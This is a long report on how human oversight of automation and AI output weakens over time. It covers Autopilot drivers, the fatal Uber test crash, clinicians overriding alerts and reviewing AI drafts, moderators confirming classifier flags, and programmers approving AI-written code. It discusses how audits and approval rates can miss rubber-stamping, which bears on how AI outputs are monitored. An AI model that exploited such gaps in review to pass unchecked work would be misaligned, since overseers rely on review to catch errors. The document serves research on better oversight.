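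In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, 98% of which ended at the first, silent stage. From the first week to the fourth, the estimated rate of first-stage warnings rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

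Mueller and colleagues explain both trends by saying that drivers had learned the system's timing, so they let their attention wander more often but for shorter periods and responded before the warnings became unpleasant. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share spent looking away from both road and screen rose by 9. After a warning ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

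About half of all warnings were false alarms, in which the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The share of false alarms fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. Combined with the warning rates, this implies that warnings to drivers whose hands really were off the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles. The 26% rise in first-stage warnings therefore understates how much behavior changed.

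When the Tesla drivers had their hands off the wheel, they put one back about 2.8 seconds after the warning appeared, as quickly in the fourth week as in the first. In the app-store experiment, by contrast, students stopped heeding a familiar warning. The drivers had learned that the system required them to nudge the wheel, not to watch the road. A clerk who must tick a box to confirm having read each letter could similarly learn to tick it promptly without reading the letter.

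The harsher measures may have had some effect. Autopilot locked drivers out nine times in the first week but once in the fourth. However, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline may largely reflect one person's learning. Mueller and colleagues coded behavior only from ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after it, so their data don't show how distracted drivers were during the rest of a trip.

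Lockouts may be fairly common among regular users. In a survey described in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, about 40% of people who used Autopilot or its rival Super Cruise said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, though some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout. Fortune (2024) reported that IIHS rated the attention safeguards of 14 systems in March 2024 and found only one acceptable and none good.

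Interviews cover a longer period than the trials, though they depend on what drivers remember and admit. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla users, who had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months. Interviewees described becoming more relaxed about where they kept their eyes, hands and feet. Some reported falling asleep, or hanging weights on the steering wheel so that the sensor would register hands. However, 47 said that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings.

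Most of the participants recruited by Nordhoff and colleagues also had access to an unfinished version of Full Self-Driving, which worked on city streets and made more mistakes. Users said they had to supervise it constantly, and 25 reported it increased their workload. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people check a machine less when it is consistently reliable. But city streets also demand more attention than highways. The participants also came from online Tesla communities, whose members may not be typical drivers.

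### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an operator, whose job was to supervise the automation, sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the events and documented that the operator missed the hazard in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

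Uber required the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and note unusual events on a tablet. The car depended heavily on her. Uber had programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency, without alerting her, to avoid braking hard at false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow only gradually. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this was off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other.

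The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

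The operator was experienced. She had worked for Uber since June 2017, had completed a three-week training program and had supervised the car on the same route 73 times. Uber's test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times in all. No one had reprimanded her, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the reward on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which don't show whether an operator is watching the road.

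When the operator began training, each Uber car carried two people, one at the wheel and one who logged events on a laptop. In the fall of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. A new tablet had made logging simpler, and the change let the company run more cars. In the NTSB's view, the change also gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have spotted the pedestrian or reminded her of her duties.

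Each car also had a camera pointed at the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone ban. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's footage before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". It listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

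There is strong evidence that the driver was distracted, but it is less clear that her attention had declined over months. The investigators analyzed her gaze on a single trip and based their finding of complacency on earlier research into how people monitor automation, not on a comparison with her own first weeks in the job. She may have watched the road carefully at first and relaxed during her 73 laps, or she may equally have started watching television as soon as no colleague sat beside her. On her first lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

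When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system monitored the operator's gaze. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video.

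## Clinicians responding to computer alerts and AI drafts

Hospital records cover far longer periods than the driving trials, which lasted a month or two. When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's file, the hospital's software may display an alert, for example that the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug or is due for a vaccination. The doctor can act on the alert or override it. The software logs each response, so researchers can examine years of decisions.

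Alerts reverse the usual arrangement in AI review, because the computer checks the doctor. The doctor must still judge whether the computer is right, and the alert often adds nothing useful. Inattention raises the rejection rate for alerts but lowers it for AI-drafted letters, because a doctor who has stopped reading will override an alert or approve a letter to get back to work as quickly as possible.

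### Two explanations for alert fatigue

In earlier research, clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, but Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that the term covers two different ideas.

One possible explanation for why clinicians ignore alerts is overload. They receive more alerts than they have time to sort, and because many are uninformative, they dismiss useful ones too. If this is right, clinicians should respond better once the hospital switches off the uninformative alerts. The other explanation is desensitization, which is habituation in a clinical setting. On this account, an alert should work best when new and steadily lose its effect, even if it is the only one in the system. The hospital would have to retire the alert or change how it looks to restore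 the effect. Approval prompts in software tools could fail for either reason.

Researchers have often used the term "alert fatigue" without saying how they would recognize it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quote a definition that covers only desensitization, but add that fatigue with one type of alert may spread to others.

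Doctors describe both processes. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some found that alerts took too much time and effort to interpret. Others recognized an alert by its title or color and dismissed it without reading further, and one called alerts "part of the furniture". Some had started paying attention again after making a mistake or changing roles, but they expected the habit to return. One doctor described becoming complacent again once nothing had gone wrong for a long time.

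### A test in primary care

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations with records from a network of community health centers in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, which left almost no room for a decline, so most of the evidence comes from the reminders.

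Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per patient encounter, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These reductions are relative. If a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, a 30% reduction for each extra reminder would lower the rate to 14% with four reminders and about 10% with five. The number of reminders accepted per visit would also fall, from 0.60 with three to 0.56 with four and 0.49 with five.

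The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. This counts against the idea that busy clinicians become too tired to deal with alerts, although yearly totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was on a particular afternoon.

To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues looked for reminders that the network introduced during the study and kept running for at least six months. Six had enough data, from 46 clinicians. If clinicians had become desensitized, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, followed that pattern, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined. The remaining three showed no clear pattern.

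The evidence for overload is therefore stronger, but the study does not rule out desensitization. These clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If they had learned to ignore reminders in general, the acceptance rate for a new one would have started low and stayed low. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure may have hidden such an effect.

The finding about repeated reminders also fits either explanation. Ancker and colleagues count repeats as uninformative and so as part of overload, but seeing the same reminder again also causes habituation. A third possibility is that clinicians had already made up their minds. They overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it.

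### An alert that lost its effect

In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) tracked how 178 physicians responded to an alert about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial, and found that the response rate declined over 36 weeks. According to Health Data Management, a trade publication, physicians responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and 35% at the end. The rate dropped by 2.7% in each two-week period before leveling off. (Ancker and colleagues give the drop as 2.7% a week, but at that pace the rate would have ended below 20%.) The share of alerts that led to a referral fell further, from about 33% to 9%.

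Some of the fall in referrals may have occurred because later alerts were less worth acting on, rather than because physicians paid less attention. By then, physicians had probably referred many of the suitable patients or learned that those patients did not want to take part. Neither Embi and Leonard's abstract nor the press account gives the number of later alerts that concerned suitable patients.

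The two studies differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. The trial alert was a request to help with research, so physicians could ignore it without neglecting the patient's care, whereas the New York reminders concerned care that the patient was due. Physicians also responded to half of the trial alerts at the start, so the response rate had plenty of room to fall. Embi and Leonard studied 178 physicians responding to one alert, while Ancker and colleagues studied 46 clinicians and six reminders. Some of those clinicians accepted no reminders in a given month, and a gradual decline could easily go undetected in such sparse data.

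### When overriding is the right decision

In *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues analyzed 611,192 drug allergy alerts from two large Boston hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 83.3% of them in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, so the share they heeded fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%.

Many of the prescribers will have changed over the ten years, however, so the trend describes the hospitals rather than particular people. The mix of alerts changed too. Almost half were for narcotic painkillers, up from a third at one of the hospitals in the late 1990s. Prescribers overrode these slightly more often than the average alert, but the difference is too small to explain much of the rise. Repeat alerts may matter more, because prescribers overrode 89.7% of them but only 77.4% of first-time alerts. If repeats made up a growing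 share, the override rate would have risen even if prescribers had treated each kind of alert as before.

When prescribers gave a reason for overriding an alert, about half the time they wrote that the patient had already tolerated the drug. An alert can also be wrong because the allergy record is wrong. Légat and colleagues describe a group of patients whose skin tests had shown no penicillin allergy. Of the 55 who returned to the hospital within a year, 20 had the allergy listed on their records again without good reason.

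Clinicians are right to override useless alerts. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarizes a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which clinicians overrode 81% of warnings for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate, so on those figures a high override rate mostly reflects bad alerts.

Légat and colleagues put the number of overrides in that study at 128,157 over three years. If reviewers would have faulted just 4% of them, clinicians should have heeded about 5,000 more warnings. Some of the overrides in Boston also look worrying, because prescribers overrode 74% of alerts in which the patient's record listed a potentially life-threatening reaction to the very drug they were ordering. Topaz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded patients who had tolerated the drug or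 reported no allergy.

Like the approval rate, the override rate doesn't separate sound decisions from careless ones. It can also improve without any change in behavior. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate for drug interaction alerts fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without reading any of them more carefully.

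*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors in Seoul who had all worked with the same prescribing software for 18 months, which avoided the problem of changing staff. The software's alerts appeared under the prescription as the doctor typed and did not block anything. Doctors overrode 62% of 2.7 million alerts. The override rate began to rise after the twelfth month, and on average each doctor's rate was about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

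Simple habituation should have had its largest effect in the first weeks, so a rise in overrides that began after a year needs another explanation. Cha and colleagues suggest that doctors had become familiar with the system or that fatigue had accumulated. But the number of alerts also rose after the first year, and overrides increased most among doctors who received many alerts, which fits better with doctors being overloaded. Cha and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, so the doctors may also have been right to reject the additional alerts.

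Ray and colleagues propose a better way to measure alert fatigue, as a large and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. To use this measure, someone would have to review the cases and decide which alerts deserved a response, which is a lot of work with a million alerts. Only three of the 22 reviews in their analysis reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

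### How carefully clinicians check AI drafts

Clinicians now also review text that AI has written for them. Some ask a general chatbot to draft a discharge summary or a referral letter. Others use an AI scribe, which records the conversation with the patient and turns it into a medical note. In both cases the clinician is supposed to correct the draft before it enters the patient's record.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and its affiliated university. Of 126 respondents, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT. These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line before using them. Almost two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety.

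Users with more trust in the accuracy of AI text checked a smaller share of it, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Those who had encountered a serious error checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had not. Trust may make people careless, and a bad experience may make them careful again, as some of the Australian doctors described. But each person answered the survey only once, and the influence could run the other way. Clinicians who check more drafts will find more errors and may trust the AI less as a result.

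The unchecked 30% may reflect selective checking rather than neglect. Stoiacovici and colleagues note that experienced users may concentrate on the tasks and passages where they expect errors. Their reliance would be well calibrated if those expectations are right, but nobody knows how often these tools make mistakes in Romanian medical documents. The figures also depend on people's estimates of their own diligence.

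In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) studied 1,868 physicians in an American hospital network who gained access to an AI scribe called Abridge. Compared with their own first month, physicians were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep an AI-generated note in months two to five, and about 12 points more likely in months six to twelve. When they used the AI's text, they left 80% to 90% of it unchanged. This share looks roughly stable in the monthly averages, although Aslim and colleagues also report that it rose as individual physicians gained experience.

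Aslim and colleagues interpret the trend as growing reliance on the scribe. They think physicians learned to structure their consultations to suit it, and they found that physicians recorded more audio per note over time. The notes may also have improved because the company updated its software, or physicians may have read them less carefully. The study did not measure how many errors the notes contained or how many the physicians corrected, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. For the same reason, it is unclear whether it is good that physicians spent less and less time writing notes.

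The amount of editing is a poor measure of the share of errors that reviewers catch. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-written notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 2% to 69%, probably in large part because of personal style and specialty. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a simulation in which supervising physicians often edited an experimental diagnostic AI's notes, in many cases just to shorten them. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care reflected in the edited notes.

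In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Since this was a single test, it does not show whether the physicians had become less careful.

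Clinicians can be much better at catching errors that are easy to see. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, but to notice a diagnosis missing from a fluent summary, the reader has to compare the draft with the original record or remember what the patient said. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which AI-generated versions contained more errors than those by physicians, mostly omissions.

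### Finding polyps without the AI

A clinician who checks every draft carefully still needs the skill to recognize a mistake. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors lose such skill when they work with AI in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video.

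Four centers in Poland introduced this software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only the examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

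The study compared examinations done without AI, so it bears on deskilling but cannot show whether doctors check the AI's marks less carefully as months go by. If the decline is real and the AI caused it, the doctors had become worse at searching unaided, either because they had lost some skill or because they had got used to waiting for a mark to appear. Either change would make them less likely to notice an adenoma that the AI had missed.

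It is also uncertain whether AI caused the decline. The patients before and after were different people, and nobody knows how many had adenomas, so the detection rate does not measure how often doctors found the adenomas that were there. The study had no comparison group of centers that had never introduced AI. The doctors were also busier. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second, and a rushed doctor may miss more. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

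The examinations with AI add to the doubt about whether the doctors had lost skill. In those, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked without AI before the software arrived. Since the software is supposed to help, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the heavier workload may have lowered detection with and without AI. But the difference is small enough to be chance, so it cannot settle the question.

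## Moderators reviewing content flagged by AI

Many social media moderators spend most of their working time judging content that software has flagged, whereas clinicians handle alerts and drafts between patients. A classifier, a program trained to recognize posts that break the rules, picks out suspect content, and a moderator decides whether to remove it. Platforms record enormous numbers of these decisions but publish very little about how often their moderators are wrong.

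### From upload to decision

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, describes the usual process in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), based partly on discussions with six companies, including Facebook and YouTube. When someone uploads a post, software first compares it with databases of known banned material and blocks any copies. Other posts typically go live within seconds. A classifier then estimates how likely each post is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the platform may remove the post automatically, which is common with spam. Otherwise the post joins a queue for human review, along with posts users have reported, and often stays visible while it waits.

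Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, orders its review queue by how likely a post is to break the rules, how fast it is spreading and how much harm it could do. The moderator then removes the post or leaves it up, and the user can usually appeal. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, reports that a typical commercial moderator reviews hundreds of items a day and has seconds for each. Blackwell also describes the performance standards as unrealistic and the policies as complex and often changing.

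The AI output under review here is the flag, so the catch rate is the share of wrong flags that a moderator rejects. To get through the queue quickly, moderators can rubber-stamp by removing everything the classifier flags if most flags are right, or by leaving everything up if most are wrong, much as clinicians override useless alerts. Which shortcut works better depends largely on how the company has set its confidence thresholds. Ofcom points out that posts flagged by neither the classifier nor a user never reach the queue, so moderators can't catch them.

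Some newer systems explain their flags to the moderator. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, describes language models that cite the relevant policy clause and write out reasons to help experts with hard cases. These explanations could improve decisions, but a moderator with only a few seconds may read them and skim the post.

Moderators' mistakes can also feed back into the software, because companies train classifiers on examples that people have judged. If moderators confirm wrong flags, the next version may learn to make the same mistakes. Moderators and the classifier would then agree more often, and the company could easily mistake this for an improvement in both.

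### What an audit can detect

A company can check its moderators by having a second person judge a sample of the posts they reviewed. The moderator's accuracy score is the share of decisions on which the two agree. This is much better evidence than an approval rate, but a single score can hide rubber-stamping.

If 95% of the flags in a queue are right, a moderator who removes every flagged post without looking will make the right decision 95% of the time. A careful colleague who rejects 80% of the wrong flags, and mistakenly rejects 2% of the right ones, will make the right decision 97% of the time. With so small a difference, an audit of 100 decisions from each could easily rank the first moderator higher by chance, even though that moderator catches none of the wrong flags.

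Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, also object to accuracy as a measure of automated moderation because it is not very informative when one kind of case is much more common than the other. They recommend two measures, precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed). An audit of moderators could likewise report separately how many wrong flags and how many correct flags they rejected.

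A second reviewer who can see both the flag and the first moderator's decision has two reasons to agree without much thought. If both people have come to trust the classifier too much, they will usually agree and the audit will find nothing wrong. Hiding the flag and the first decision from the second reviewer avoids this, and planted errors would provide cases with known answers.

A company that kept such scores for years could compare them with each moderator's length of service, but no such comparison appears to be public. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy draws on experience as a data scientist in a company's trust and safety team to argue that platforms already sample and re-judge content for internal use but rarely publish the results. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions,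 but more than six years later it had not done so. Even published scores could hide a decline if companies dismiss moderators who do badly in audits.

### Experiments on repetition and AI advice

Moderators see some false claims repeatedly, and people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before (the illusory truth effect). *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, who worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs. The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

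Repetition increased belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. The moderators had apparently become more willing to accept anything familiar, with no sign that they had become worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, Lin and colleagues asked some participants to rate the headlines' accuracy the first time they saw them. In this group, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable. Larger experiments with the general public in India and the Philippines gave the same result. Moderators who check posts for misinformation may therefore have some protection, because their job already involves asking whether a claim is true, while checking for nudity or threats does not.

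These experiments involved no AI, and each took place in one sitting, so they cannot show what happens to moderators over months. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the effect grows with further exposures. They also cite press reports in which former moderators described gradually coming to doubt aspects of the Holocaust. If that happens often, review can get worse even without a decline in attention, because moderators who examine every post carefully may still let through false claims they have come to believe.

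The best evidence on AI advice comes from a Google DeepMind study of online raters rather than professional moderators. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini. An AI fact-checker rated the same sentences. The researchers accepted its rating when its confidence was above 62% and left the remaining 280 sentences to people, much as a platform sends uncertain cases to moderators. The AI was right on only 60.5% of those 280 sentences.

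Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's work, and a tenth worked unaided. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and the passages the AI had selected as evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI was right (79.3% correct, against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). The screens warned raters in several places that the AI's material could mislead them, but the warnings did not prevent these drops in accuracy.

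Raters made these mistakes within a session of one to three hours, which points to automation bias rather than a gradual decline. But Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. The selected evidence no longer helped, and raters who used a version of the assistant that showed verdicts and confidence were less accurate overall than those who worked alone. The researchers attribute the change to the raters' growing skill, which left them with less to gain from a mediocre assistant and more to lose by following it.

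A platform that tested its assistant once, on new recruits, could therefore keep using it after it started to do harm, even if nobody had become less attentive. However, the second round may not have included the same people as the first, so the comparison cannot show how any one person changed.

Suggestions can also improve judgments. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 participants decided disputes between customers and merchants from the Chinese review site Dianping. Participants who worked alone showed several biases in favor of the more powerful party. Most of these biases were weaker among those who also received suggestions labeled as AI, though one was stronger and a new one appeared. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgments and made sure they were good, so the experiment shows that people take such suggestions into account,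 but not whether they would reject bad ones.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) is a rare study of working moderators. Twenty-five experienced moderators at Snapchat reviewed 2,400 posts in three settings and decided faster when they had structured explanations. The faster decisions are hard to interpret because an explanation may help moderators find the offending words, or they may read it instead of the post. A quick decision is also not necessarily careless. In *BiasX* (2023), crowdworkers acting as moderators took a median of 11 to 15 seconds to judge an online post, depending on the condition.

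### Appeals and official reports

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024 and requires companies to publish reports on their moderation. The passage on accuracy, which Wei and colleagues quote, requires only indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate "of the automated means", so a company can comply without publishing any error rate for its human reviewers.

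The reports also leave it unclear which decisions people reviewed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to follow a common EU format, along with 630 million records of individual decisions. Every platform's data had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their summaries but did not describe those actions as fully automated in their records of individual decisions. Such contradictions prevent outsiders from reliably counting the decisions in which a moderator took part.

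Appeals provide a second judgment on real cases. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them. The error rate across all decisions could be lower, because people who think a decision was unfair are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the wronged users appeal but only 13% of the others do, about 30% of the appeals will deserve to succeed, even though the error rate is 10%.

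A change in the reversal rate is also hard to interpret. Davy reports that Meta took action against 66.6 million items of adult nudity and sexual content in one quarter of late 2024, about twice as many as in the quarter before. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta had probably made more mistakes, but the figures cannot show how many, or whether classifiers or people made them. Appeal reviewers may also be careless, and if they began to confirm earlier decisions without checking them, the reversal rate would fall and the platform's moderation would appear to have improved.

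Users can take some disputes to an outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, so that the platform's own reviewers don't make the final check. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre examined 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. Someone cared enough to pursue each of these disputes, so the percentage is weak evidence about ordinary decisions. The total number of disputes that users win is even weaker evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) describes a large number of default decisions, which users win because the platform did not provide the content.

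The Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews Meta's decisions, examined a video in which a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement. One human reviewer then decided that it broke Meta's rules, and another decided that it did not. Meta's experts sided with the second reviewer, and the Board agreed that the video should stay up. The first reviewer had therefore agreed with a mistaken flag, but might have reached the same decision without it. The second reviewer's decision shows that reviewers do not always follow a flag.

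In other cases, no person reviewed the AI's decision. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a classifier that removed a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed such images for medical purposes. Meta then improved the software to recognize context better. Over 30 days in 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that Meta would previously have removed. Checking whether those reviewers corrected the classifier would be a good test of their attention, but the Board gives no figures for their decisions.

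### Quotas, fatigue and distress

It is not known whether moderators become less critical of a classifier as they get used to it, because no public study appears to have followed the same moderators through months of AI-assisted work and checked their decisions against known answers. There is good evidence that a wrong AI verdict can mislead a rater, and that repetition can change what a moderator believes.

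If a study found that moderators were confirming flags faster and missing more errors, habituation to the AI would be only one possible cause. A moderator with a quota may have no time to look closely, even if they distrust the classifier. The effect of a quota should appear as soon as the company raises it and fade when the company lowers it. Fatigue should build over a shift and ease after rest. Distress depends more on the material, and a moderator may decide quickly just to get a violent video off the screen. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn note in *Inside content moderation* that the cases left for people are often the most complex and upsetting.

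Moderators' accuracy can also fall because the queue changes, even if they work exactly as before. As classifiers take over more of the easy cases, moderators face a larger share of difficult ones. They may also misapply new rules each time policy changes.

Platforms could separate some of these causes using records they probably already have, because the same queue can contain posts flagged by a classifier and posts reported by users. Quotas, fatigue and distress should affect decisions about both. If a moderator's accuracy fell over several months only on the posts the classifier had flagged, and the difficulty of the two groups had not changed, growing reliance on the AI would be the likelier explanation. The comparison would work best if moderators could see where each report came from, since otherwise they would have no way to trust one source more than the other.

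## Programmers reviewing code written by AI agents

Programmers who review AI-written code leave a far more public record than social media moderators do. On GitHub, anyone can see who reviewed a change to an open-source program, what they wrote and what they decided. Many reviewers handle code from both AI agents and people, so researchers can compare how they treat the two. Much new software now depends on such reviews. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report using AI to write at least 75% of their new code.

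To change a shared program, a programmer or an AI agent opens a pull request, which lists the lines to add and remove. Reviewers read it, can attach inline comments to particular lines, and end each review by approving the pull request, requesting changes, or only commenting. Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the change into the program. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, describe code review as both a check on quality and a way for a team to share knowledge and settle who is responsible for what.

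Many code reviews were brief long before AI agents arrived. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a few reviewers typically approved a change quickly after little discussion. A fast approval today is therefore weak evidence that AI has made reviewers careless.

### Seven months of reviews on GitHub

Yu and colleagues used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. They analyzed 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025, written by the 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

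Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

The researchers also divided the reviews into ten equal groups (deciles) by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. From the first decile to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and inline comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues also give the 11.2% and 5.6% figures as a comparison of the two halves, but averaging the deciles gives a smaller drop, from about 8.9% to 6.7%.

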